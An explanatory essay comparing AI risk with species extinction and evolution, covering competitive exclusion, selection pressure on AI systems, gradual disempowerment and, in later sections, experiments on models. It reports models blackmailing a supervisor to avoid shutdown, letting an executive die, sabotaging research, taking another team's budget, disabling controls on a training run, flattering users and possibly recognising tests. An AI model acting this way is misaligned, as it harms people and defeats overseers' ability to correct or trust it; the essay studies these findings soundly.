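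A small, scattered population can die out through bad luck, such as a run of hard winters or too few births. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* suggests that Neanderthals may have become stranded in poorer areas and cut off from one another, even though plenty of suitable land remained. Genetic evidence complicates this explanation. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, recovered DNA from 27 Neanderthals in Belgium and France, some of the last in that part of Europe. Harmful mutations had not built up over time, and the best-preserved genome showed no sign of recent inbreeding. Neanderthals were much less numerous than modern humans, but these groups do not seem to have been in genetic decline.

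Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA, so the two populations interbred. But most of the surviving evidence is of Neanderthal DNA entering modern humans. Researchers have sequenced the genomes of 13 modern humans from Eurasia who lived more than 40,000 years ago. All 13 had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues looked for recent modern human ancestry in ten late Neanderthals. Recent mixing would have left long stretches of modern human DNA, which later generations break into shorter pieces. They found only short stretches, which probably date from much earlier contact.

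This counts against the idea that modern humans gradually absorbed these Neanderthals through interbreeding. It doesn't show that the two groups avoided each other, because the children of mixed couples might have grown up mainly among modern humans, for example, or mixing might have affected only a few Neanderthal groups that nobody has sampled.

Competition remains a plausible explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance. Modern humans could have taken the best hunting grounds without attacking anyone, and *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that nobody has substantiated claims of direct confrontation. Modern humans' advantage is less clear. Researchers often suggest that Neanderthals ate a narrower diet, but *Contextualizing wild cereal harvesting at Middle Palaeolithic Ghar-e Boof* reports research that found their diet was more complex than that. It also mentions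 new technologies and symbolic culture as other possible factors.

The Neanderthals show that an intelligent, tool-using population can disappear within a few thousand years of meeting a similar one. We can't tell from their disappearance whether modern humans needed to be much more intelligent, or whether being more numerous was enough.

### How one species can crowd out another

Competition between two populations can eliminate one of them even if they never fight. The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause studied this in the 1930s. He is usually credited with the competitive exclusion principle, which holds that two species cannot coexist indefinitely in a uniform environment if they use the same resources in exactly the same way.

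Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had already worked out the standard equations in the 1920s. If N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of two species, they change over time as follows:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂)/K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁)/K₂

Here r is how fast a species grows when it has plenty of room. K is its carrying capacity, the number the environment could support without the other species. The competition effect α₁₂ measures how much room one member of species 2 takes from species 1, compared with one extra member of species 1. A species grows when the expression in brackets is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

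Suppose two species each have a carrying capacity of 100. Each member of species 2 takes up 1.5 of species 1's places, while each member of species 1 takes up only 0.5 of species 2's. Species 1 already has 100 members when a few members of species 2 arrive. The newcomers have room for 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 50, so they multiply. As they approach 100 members, they take up nearly 150 of species 1's places, more than the 100 that exist, and species 1 shrinks until none are left.

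If both competition effects are 0.5, neither species can drive out the other. A species that becomes rare still has room for 50, so it recovers. Both populations settle at about 67, where N = 100 − 0.5N. They coexist because each species limits its own growth more than its rival's.

A mild competitor can still win if it becomes numerous enough. Suppose both effects stay at 0.5, but species 2 has a carrying capacity of 1,000. Each member of species 2 hinders species 1 only half as much as another member of species 1 would, so 1,000 of them have the same effect as 500 extra members of species 1. That exceeds species 1's carrying capacity of 100, and species 1 dies out. It survives only if species 2's carrying capacity is below 200.

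Real cases are rarely this clear-cut. The thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, disappeared from mainland Australia around the time people introduced the dingo, and survived in Tasmania, which dingoes never reached. That looks like competitive exclusion, but other changes were also happening on the mainland.

The equations predict human extinction only if people and AI systems depend on the same limited resources and AI expands until it leaves too little for people to feed themselves. The shared resources would most likely be electricity and land, since data centres, factories and solar farms need both, while machines don't need food. The equations also assume that nothing stops the expansion, because they leave out laws, property and bargaining. In a real economy, AI might crowd people out through prices. If machines could earn more than people from the same field or power station, they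 could outbid people for it, much as the car displaced the horse.

Some of these conditions may fail. Machines might settle in deserts or in space and leave farmland alone, as two bird species can share a tree by feeding at different heights. They might also raise humanity's carrying capacity with better crops and cheaper power. The model treats each carrying capacity, K, as fixed, though people have raised their own many times. The equations can show how exclusion would work, but the values that determine whether it happens depend on the AI's goals and on what people allow it to take.

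### Cooperation, avoidance and indifference

In *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez draws on biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other, and that extinction is the exception. He sees no reason to expect anything different from humans and a misaligned AGI.

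His best example of cooperation between species that could hurt each other is from Ethiopia, where wolves wander among gelada monkeys without eating their young. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. *Are AIs like animals* describes how humans and wolves hunted the same big game and endangered each other before people began to domesticate wolves in Siberia around 23,000 years ago. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a species that helps another has a negative competition effect on it. With both effects at −0.5 and both carrying capacities at 100, each population would settle at 200.

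Brennan-Marquez uses jellyfish as an example of avoidance. People could kill a great many of them but find it easier to swim somewhere else. Rival gangs and large companies also seldom try to destroy each other completely, because the weaker side hits back and each further step is harder. Indifference is the most common relationship, since people never think about most species. He says plankton would be foolish to organise their lives around the danger of human conquest.

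Other animals do well around people without anyone trying to help them. Rats and pigeons live on what people leave behind, and rats have survived centuries of poison and traps, partly because they breed quickly. Some larger animals have recovered since people became more tolerant of them. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's wolf population has grown by more than 1,800% since the 1960s, and its beaver population by more than 16,000%.

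Brennan-Marquez describes his subject as "mutually-powerful agents", but jellyfish and plankton have almost no power over people. His argument about retaliation requires both sides to be powerful. A gang leaves its rival alone because the rival can hurt it. People could likewise hurt an AGI about as capable as they are, but they might have no way to hurt a superintelligence. Cooperation doesn't require equal power, but the weaker side must have something to offer, as bees do. Indifference doesn't require the weaker side to be powerful or useful, but it protects that side only while the stronger side's activities do it no serious harm. Brennan-Marquez accepts this, and notes that people have devastated many rainforest species to which they were indifferent.

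He also argues that greater capability should not make extermination more likely, because it makes avoiding people easier too. This holds only if effort is all that matters to the AI. Suppose an AI would need 100 units of effort to eliminate people and 10 to avoid them, and that avoiding them also means giving up resources worth 20 units. Avoidance sets it back 30 units in total, so it leaves people alone. If a more capable AI can do either with a tenth of the effort, elimination takes 10 units, while avoidance takes 1 and still means giving up the same resources, for a total of 21, so the more capable AI does better by eliminating people.

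Brennan-Marquez could reply that a more capable AI would also find other sources of energy and materials, so human resources would matter less to it. If it gave up only 2 units by leaving people alone, instead of 20, it would again do so. That depends on whether the new supplies would satisfy the AI or it would want ours as well. Soares expects it to want both. Comparisons with jellyfish don't help much here, since people have rarely wanted the whole ocean.

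Even between equals, conflict may be harder to avoid than Barnett suggests. He saw no good reason to expect humans and AGI to misjudge each other's strength or distrust each other's promises. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks both problems are especially likely with AI of broadly human abilities, partly because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to understand its inner workings. Humans and AGI would also lack the long experience of one another that gangs and companies have.

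People would also lose their independence in some of the friendlier outcomes. Brennan-Marquez says that an AI might "farm" people for whatever they could offer, which he does not count as a catastrophe. He compares this with the life of a Bengal cat, which no longer has to search for food. But a well-fed cat has no say in whether it breeds or where it lives, and people in the same position would be disempowered. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is an even more troubling precedent because it survives only as a farm animal.

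### Choosing the cases

The history of other species can support almost any prediction about humanity's chances, depending on which species are compared. Every other human species that overlapped with ours has disappeared, as have 81% of the largest plant-eating mammals and about a third of mammal species over 10 kilograms. However, seven non-human great ape species survive, and people pose little deliberate threat to most plankton.

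Brennan-Marquez relies on the number of harmless relationships, and notes that people live alongside far more ocean species than the mammal species they have ever met. But most of those ocean species barely come into contact with us, so their number is weak evidence of how dangerous it is when species compete. Pessimists can make the opposite mistake by choosing only mammoths, which were unusually easy to hunt, and Neanderthals, which were unusually similar to their human rivals.

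It makes more sense to choose cases that share the likely causes of extinction. In this history, the animals that bred slowly and had something people wanted were in the greatest danger. Humans also breed slowly, and they hold land and energy that an AI might want. An AI that spread across the Earth's surface would therefore put us in a position more like the mammoth's than the plankton's, while one that stayed in a few data centres might hardly affect us. But choosing either comparison assumes how far the AI would expand, which is a large part of what we wanted to learn from it.

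### Does intelligence help a species last?

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions whether general intelligence is a successful trait, measuring success by how long a lineage lasts. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have changed little in more than 450 million. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago and about 76% of species died out, small bodies, varied diets and burrows helped animals survive. Mammals developed larger brains only afterwards. Klotz also cites research finding that larger-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction today because they take longer to raise fewer young.

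He claims that intelligence is the only survival strategy that endangers the species using it, which he calls the existential risk paradox. People took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He thinks AGI would have the same problem even if its makers gave it the right goals, because any system with such broad abilities could change the world in ways it failed to predict.

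The comparison with horseshoe crabs is not quite fair, since it compares one species with a lineage of many. Humans belong to the mammal lineage, which is more than 200 million years old. Klotz concedes that we only see the simple organisms that survived, and that humans' 300,000-year record is too short to show that intelligence is harmful. He also takes seriously the objection that an intelligent species might one day deflect an asteroid, which no crab could do.

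A species that doesn't last long can still harm others. Humans may be one of the briefer successes in the history of life, but they have already outlasted the mammoth. An AI that destroyed itself after a thousand years would be a failure by Klotz's measure, but humans could have died out in the first of those centuries.

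## Natural selection as a model of AI development

Mammoths and Neanderthals lost out to modern humans, whom natural selection had shaped to survive and reproduce. Natural selection has not shaped today's AI systems this way, but some researchers think that competition soon will. They see AI systems as a lineage that could outcompete humans.

Other writers use evolution as a precedent for AI training. Selection for reproduction produced people who use contraception, so training for good behaviour might produce machines with other goals. The two arguments rest on different evidence, and one could be right even if the other is wrong.

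### Competition as a selector

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires DNA: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argued that AI systems will meet all three.

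Companies and armies will want AI agents with different skills and goals, so the agents will vary. Engineers make new systems by copying, adjusting or imitating old ones, and even a system they train from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. Customers then adopt some systems and drop others. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers. Microsoft prevented people from removing Internet Explorer, but they stopped using it because it was slow and many pages didn't work in it. Microsoft retired it in 2022, and the company's newer browser, Edge, uses the same technology as Google's Chrome.

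Hendrycks expects this competition to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own design at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother then mates again sooner. A male that cared for every cub would have fewer of his own, so a gene for such kindness wouldn't last.

Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and some extra ones. It might rarely use them, but Hendrycks expects it to do better overall, and other companies would copy it. A similar process could preserve systems that are hard to switch off. If managers can easily remove one system but depend on another for daily operations, they are more likely to remove the first. After many rounds of replacement, most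 of the remaining systems would be hard to remove, even if nobody had designed them to protect themselves.

A small advantage is enough. Suppose 1% of AI agents have a trait that makes them spread 10% faster than the rest in each cycle of copying and replacement. There is one such agent for every 99 others, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 per cycle. The two groups are equal in size when 1.1ⁿ = 99, so

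n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 cycles.

After another 48 cycles, about 99% of agents have the trait. The whole process would take nearly a century if each cycle lasted a year, but less than two years if each lasted a week. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could become so short that millions or billions of them would fit in a human lifetime. That would require AI systems to develop their successors with very little human involvement.

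The calculation shows that a slightly more successful kind of AI would take over the market, but it works for any trait, including honesty, so it doesn't show that the more successful kind would be selfish. Hendrycks's evidence for selfishness is partly historical. Engineers could inspect the rules of the chess computer Deep Blue. They later switched to deep learning, in which a network learns from data or practice, because it performed better, though it was much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up some safety for performance, but it is weaker evidence that the systems themselves will become ruthless.

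His main conclusion is that humanity could lose control of its future to AIs with little interest in human values. For people to die out, the AIs would also have to take resources that people need to live, as in competitive exclusion.

### Who chooses the survivors

Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but most dogs are not ruthless. People have decided which dogs breed, and have often killed those that attacked humans. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich use this example against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI may undergo natural selection in Lewontin's broad sense. But lions became selfish through blind selection, in which nobody chose the survivors. Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks starts with the broad sense of natural selection but then assumes the blind kind.

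Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems fully qualified when Boudry and Friederich were writing, because people decided which ones to develop, release and withdraw. AI development also differs from blind evolution in that engineers can redesign a system from scratch and borrow a good idea from any competitor, whereas a lion inherits nearly everything from two parents.

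Domestication changes the calculation above. If developers find and delete 10% of the selfish copies in each cycle, the ratio of selfish copies to others is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the trait slowly disappears. But some copies may be harder to find. If developers catch only 2% of a particular version, its ratio is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.98, or about 1.08, and it can still go from 1% to half the population in about 61 cycles.

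Boudry and Friederich argue that only an AI that was already selfish would want to hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, so such hiding can't explain how AIs became selfish in the first place. This argument works against deliberate deception. But in the calculation, the version that developers rarely catch spreads without intending to hide, just as moths that look like bark spread because birds overlook them. Boudry has since accepted that blind evolution can produce this kind of deception. He adds that it would take many generations in which deceptive systems did better than honest ones, and that in practice companies retrain models that deceive people.

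A domesticated AI could still be dangerous, as Boudry and Friederich point out. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on what the breeders want, so their argument is reassuring only to the extent that the breeders are careful.

### Breeding for intelligence

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with animals is misleading, because farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect how well humans could control them, while AI developers select for intelligence, which lets humans control other species. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes the paper they published in April 2026.

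Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* answers that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them any harder to control. This is good evidence that ability doesn't by itself create a desire to dominate. But a more general system could use its intelligence to predict and mislead the people who run it, which a chess computer can't do because it has no information about them. So the example doesn't show that people could still control such a system if it acquired an unwanted goal.

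Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" settings, in which people choose the survivors, from "ecosystem" settings, in which they don't. Tierra, a computer environment where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an ecosystem setting. Evolution in such settings has produced parasites and arms races that nobody selected for, although researchers have so far kept it inside closed environments.

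The three think some current AI research is moving in that direction. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. The rewrites can also make the agents better at improving themselves. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, two sets of programming problems, and so still determine which agents have offspring.

They also disagree about what happens once many people can copy and modify a model. Müller and colleagues say that users might select for traits such as addictiveness or the ability to evade filters, even if the original developer selected for obedience. Boudry says this is still breeding, just by many breeders, and that dogs developed in many directions for the same reason. He is right that harmful breeding is different from blind selection, but the distinction matters less to people harmed by the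 resulting system.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose an AI fails dangerously once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no dangerous failures. If customers then give the AI a million tasks a day, it will fail dangerously about ten times a day.

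Both sides agree that AI systems that reproduced without human control, or "went feral", would be dangerous. Attempts to delete them would favour the copies hardest to delete, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks some systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

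In a footnote he mentions an important exception, the large animals that humans wiped out. He says that feral AIs, unlike human hunters, would face competition from domesticated AIs on our side. That would help if the domesticated AIs were about as capable as the feral ones and stayed loyal. A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and are nothing like wolves, so a feral AI might keep much of the docility that people had bred into it.

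Müller and colleagues reply that the stakes are too high to wait for proof. They note that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, though they accept that this did not result from evolution. It is also unclear how to tell when a breeder setting has become an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

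### No drive to stay alive

Heylighen, whose frame problem objection appeared earlier, also argues that AI has no reason to compete with people. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself from food and other resources, or it dies. Natural selection has therefore given organisms an inner drive to find what keeps them alive and avoid what threatens them. A thirsty animal, for example, will walk a long way to find water.

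AI systems produce answers for people and do nothing to maintain themselves. If a data centre lost power, its AI systems would stop until staff restored the supply. Heylighen says that people select AI for usefulness, as they do other technologies, and that this makes it submissive instead of selfish. He even thinks it is too submissive, since chatbots have encouraged the delusions of some vulnerable users.

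Hendrycks also cites this flattery as evidence for his own view. People reward an AI for answers they believe are right, so an AI can do well by telling them what they want to hear. He argues that flattery spreads because it looks useful, even when it harms the user. Both writers could be right about how it arises. Flattery shows that an AI can try to please people and still have traits that are bad for them.

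Heylighen's point about self-maintenance is a good reason not to assume that AI has animal instincts. But natural selection can act on things that don't maintain themselves. A virus has no metabolism and relies on its host's cells to copy it, yet viruses have evolved many ways to spread. Müller and colleagues use rabies as an example of a very simple thing that evolved to manipulate much more intelligent hosts. An AI could likewise spread without a survival instinct if people kept copying it. But it would need that instinct, or a goal that gave it a reason to survive, to resist people's decision to stop copying it.

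### Replacement without an attack

People could also lose influence through their own decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles instead, people lose much of their influence, even if no AI plans a takeover.

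*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, summarises how this might happen. People would lose their jobs and then their role in making economic decisions. AI-generated material would increasingly shape culture, perhaps by exploiting human weaknesses. Government could become an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with no way for citizens to take part.

Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue by taxing people's work and spending. A general strike would threaten most of its budget, so it has a strong reason to listen. If it later gets 95% of its revenue from companies that employ only AI, the same strike would threaten at most 5%. Citizens might still be able to vote, but they would have lost one of the main things that made it risky to ignore them.

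Culture might lose a similar safeguard. Beliefs and customs have needed people to pass them on, so those that destroyed their followers tended to disappear with them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls this protection weak but real, and warns that AI could remove it by producing, choosing and spreading ideas itself. The printing press also spread ideas, but people still had to write and choose them. If AI systems could keep a culture going by themselves, an idea could spread even if it was disastrous for humans.

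*Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If these teams do better than people working without AI, they could take over important work even when their output reflects human values less well. Complexity might then make this takeover hard to undo. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes AIs that help build companies or infrastructure so complicated that only AIs can run them.

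Even if people noticed what was happening, they might not change course. They could reverse most steps while they still controlled the government and the power supply. But a country that restricted AI by itself might fall behind its rivals, so each country could carry on even if it preferred a general slowdown. People would also find it hard to agree on when to stop, because each step might make life more comfortable.

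*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of human influence as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way to get that influence back. Depending on AI for a great deal of work isn't enough. But people could keep formal authority and still be disempowered if they could no longer use it to change anything.

Gradual disempowerment therefore requires fewer assumptions about AI than most takeover scenarios do, because it could happen without superintelligence, hostile goals or a survival instinct. But it supports only the claim that people would lose control. They would die only if the economy also stopped providing for them and their governments let that happen.

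Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that humans and AI could also evolve together as a single unit if parents passed their AI devices' algorithms on to their children. Devices that helped a family to thrive would then spread with the family, so selection would favour AI that was good for people, or at least for their reproduction. Companies currently sell the same system to millions of unrelated customers instead, which favours systems that sell well, even if they harm the buyers' descendants.

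### Evolution as a precedent for training

The evolutionary arguments so far have been forecasts of which AI systems would spread. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares instead use evolution to explain why even a carefully trained system might not want what its developers intended.

Natural selection favoured genes that left many copies of themselves. Someone who wanted only to leave copies of their genes would probably donate sperm or eggs as often as possible, but very few people do. Instead, people enjoy sex, love their children and like sweet food, because for most of human history these desires usually helped them survive and reproduce. Once people could make contraceptives and calorie-free sweeteners, they could satisfy their desires for sex and sweet food without the children or calories that had made those desires spread.

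Yudkowsky and Soares think training could go wrong in the same way. Developers adjust a network until it behaves well on the training tasks, but the drives behind that behaviour might match what the developers wanted only by coincidence. An AI trained to please people might come to want certain signs of approval, and later find ways to get them without people. Heylighen retells an early example of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI that measures happiness by counting smiles fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that nobody could predict such drives in detail, just as someone watching early humans could not have predicted artificial sweeteners.

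Hendrycks expects selection to produce AIs that are good at spreading, while Yudkowsky and Soares stress that selection produced humans who don't care about spreading their genes. These claims are compatible, because an animal can spread its genes successfully without wanting to. But if selection among AIs continued for long enough, systems whose desires no longer helped them spread would become rare. So the more strongly competition shapes AI, the less likely its goals are to be accidents of training.

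### What training can correct

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope objects that Yudkowsky compares training with the wrong process. The "sharp left turn" is the prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly outgrow its developers' control over its goals. Pope points out that evolution selected genomes, while people learn most of what they know and want in detail during their lives.

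Developers can respond to an AI's unwanted answer by adjusting the connections that produced it. Evolution couldn't correct what people learned this way. It shaped brains through the genome, which has about three billion letters, far too few to specify each of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections. When someone first used a condom, nothing adjusted their brain to make them want children instead. They had fewer descendants, and any effect on the population's genes would take many generations.

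Pope therefore thinks a person's learning is a better comparison for training than evolution. People today grow up in the modern world, not the Stone Age, and they like ice cream because they have eaten it and enjoyed it. In that sense they learned to want what their brains rewarded, which suggests that an AI would also learn to do what its training rewarded.

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) that humans aren't a good example of failed alignment. There are about eight billion people, so humans have been extremely successful at passing on their genes. However, reliable contraception has been widely available for only a few generations, and women in more than half of the world's countries now have too few children to keep the population steady. The worry about AI also concerns what it would do once it had new powers, so successful alignment before then is only limited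 reassurance.

Pope is right that developers can correct an AI much faster and more precisely than evolution could correct a person. But they can correct only the faults they notice, and they can change a network's connections without knowing what goals those connections represent. Suppose human judges mark an AI's answers to 1,000 questions and are mistaken about 30 of them. An AI that always tells the truth scores 970, while an AI that always tells the judges what they believe scores 1,000. Training acts directly on the network, but with those marks it would still favour the second AI.

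Training also can't easily include the situation that matters most, in which an AI really could take control and get away with it. Developers can simulate it, but a capable AI might recognise the simulation. Similarly, our ancestors never had to choose between having children and using contraceptives, so nothing in their history tested which they would prefer.

Comparing training with childhood gives mixed evidence too. Parents correct their children thousands of times, and most children become reasonably decent adults, but few end up wanting exactly what their parents wanted. An AI that turned out as well as the average person might be fairly safe as an assistant, but people have much less reason to trust an average person with absolute power.

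Evolution is therefore a real example of a selection process that produced minds with goals of their own, but we can't infer from one example how often training will do the same. The human case is also less extreme than it can sound, because most people still love their children, even if they have only one or two. If an AI's goals differed from its developers' intentions by about as much, it might still care about people in some form. Or it might value people only for some property they have, as we value sugar for its sweetness, and replace us with something that has more of that property.

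### Welcoming a successor

Some people who expect machines to replace humans think this would be good. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his book *Mind Children* (1988), described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would inherit our culture but not our genes. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his talk *AI Succession* (2023) that people should prepare for the succession and not resist it. Hendrycks also cites the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who finds it beautiful to be a small part of a universe growing more complex, and Google co-founder Larry Page. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Page thinks that letting digital minds be free would almost certainly turn out well.

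Hendrycks replies that these thinkers seem to confuse evolution with progress. Natural selection favours whatever spreads, including the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes ants climb blades of grass so that grazing animals will eat them. Selection also left humans with an appetite for sugar and fat that now makes many of them ill. It might be bad for AIs too. If selection kept rewarding AIs that exploited generous ones, they could end up in endless conflict, wasting their resources on attack and defence.

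A supporter of succession could accept all this and still hope for successors who were wiser, kinder or happier than people. The value of the future would then depend on what the successors were like, and their victory over humans would be no evidence that they had those qualities. Parents usually hope their children will surpass them without wanting to be killed by them, and someone could likewise admire the successors but object to their killing the people already here.

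Even someone who cared only about humanity's AI successors would have little reason to hurry. Hendrycks argues that developing AI more slowly would, at worst, give up a few galaxies for each year of delay. That loss is negligible compared with the risk of rushing and leaving the universe to machines whose future would be worth nothing.

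## Experiments in which AI models can harm people to reach a goal

The comparison with evolution suggests how an AI might develop goals its developers never intended, but we can't use it to predict whether a particular system would harm someone to reach a goal. Researchers have started to test language models for this behavior. They invent a situation, give the model a goal and tools such as an email account, leave a harmful option open, and count how often the model takes it. The people and companies are fictional, so nobody is harmed.

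### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known of these experiments is *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released in June 2025. In one scenario, a model reads company emails implying that a supervisor plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both used blackmail 96% of the time. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

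Another scenario let the models kill an executive by cancelling a life-saving emergency alert. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), reports that some models took harmful actions there too. Anthropic itself called the set-up "extremely contrived". A contrived case can still show that a model has no firm rule against causing a death, but it gives little evidence about how often a model would face such a choice, or whether it would choose the same way if the executive were real.

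The models were under two kinds of pressure, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the company's wishes and the goal in their instructions. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) gives "serving American interests" as an example of such a goal. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes models acting against the company's interests and human safety when they faced competing goals or replacement.

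If only the threat of replacement led AI models to harm people, people could avoid much of the danger by retiring old systems carefully. But if a conflict of goals is enough, an AI might harm people who had no plans to switch it off, because they stood in the way of its task.

### Why later Claude models stopped

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later investigated why Claude had behaved so badly. They considered whether its training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and hardly ever involved using tools. They think Claude treated its instructions in the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs usually behave in such stories.

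In a related test, where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often if the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This supports the objection that the models were playing a role, since an aim that depends on the AI's name is hardly settled. But role-play can still cause harm, because an AI playing a villain would send real threats if it were connected to a real email account.

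Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of retraining Sonnet 4. On average, it had misbehaved in 22% of runs across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations in which an AI advised people who faced moral dilemmas worked about as well. Fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also helped.

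According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original evaluation, meaning that Claude's blackmail rate there has fallen from 96% to zero.

A perfect score on a known test can be misleading, though. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

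A model might also behave well because it recognises the test. Researchers can look for signs of this in what the model writes, but it may recognise a test without writing that down. Lynch and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers suppressed the activity inside Sonnet 4.5's network that represented being tested. Its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, still far below the 96% for Opus 4. Recognising the test therefore probably explains only a small part of the improvement, unless the researchers only partly suppressed that activity.

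### The same choice in different settings

Jaipersaud and Creager studied how much these rates depend on the way experimenters present the choice. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on every combination of 14 goals and 18 harms, which gave 252 conflicts. In each, the model could cause the harm and save its goal, or refuse and lose the goal. The stakes ranged from short delays to 100 deaths.

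The model was more likely to choose harm when it rated the goal as important and the harm as mild, and the two ratings together accounted for over half of the variation in its choices between conflicts. This is fairly reassuring about trivial goals, but a model that weighs goals against harms this way may cause severe harm for a goal it rates as important enough.

They then put 94 of the conflicts into fictional scenarios and changed how the model had to respond and how much it had to work out for itself:

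| What the model had to do | Rate of harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Pick one of two labelled options | 37.5% |
| Describe its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Give a command to a software tool | 73.8% |
| Act in a mailbox, with the conflict and the harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
| Act in a mailbox, with the relevant messages open but the harmful option left for it to infer | 25.4% |
| Act in a mailbox where it first had to find the messages | 2.8% |

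The conflicts were the same throughout, but the highest blackmail rate was more than 25 times the lowest. A single blackmail rate quoted as a measure of how dangerous a model is should therefore come with a description of how the experimenters set up the choice.

In 84% of the runs behind the 2.8% figure, the model neither did the harm nor refused to do it, so refusal is a poor explanation for the low rate. In the remaining 16%, it chose harm about 17% of the time. A more capable model would presumably piece the facts together more often and therefore face the choice more often, but it might also be better trained to refuse. The 2.8% figure may therefore not hold for later systems.

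### Taking another team's budget

If contrived stories exaggerate the danger, tests based on ordinary work should find less of it. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven routine computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one, the model had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and could do so by taking credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could disable the controls that were about to end a training run.

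Ten models each attempted eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for about two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

Comparing different versions of the tasks helps explain why the models broke the rules. In the basic version, where the official procedure worked, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the experimenters blocked the official procedure, this rose to 37 of 210. Telling the model that the task was critical made no difference.

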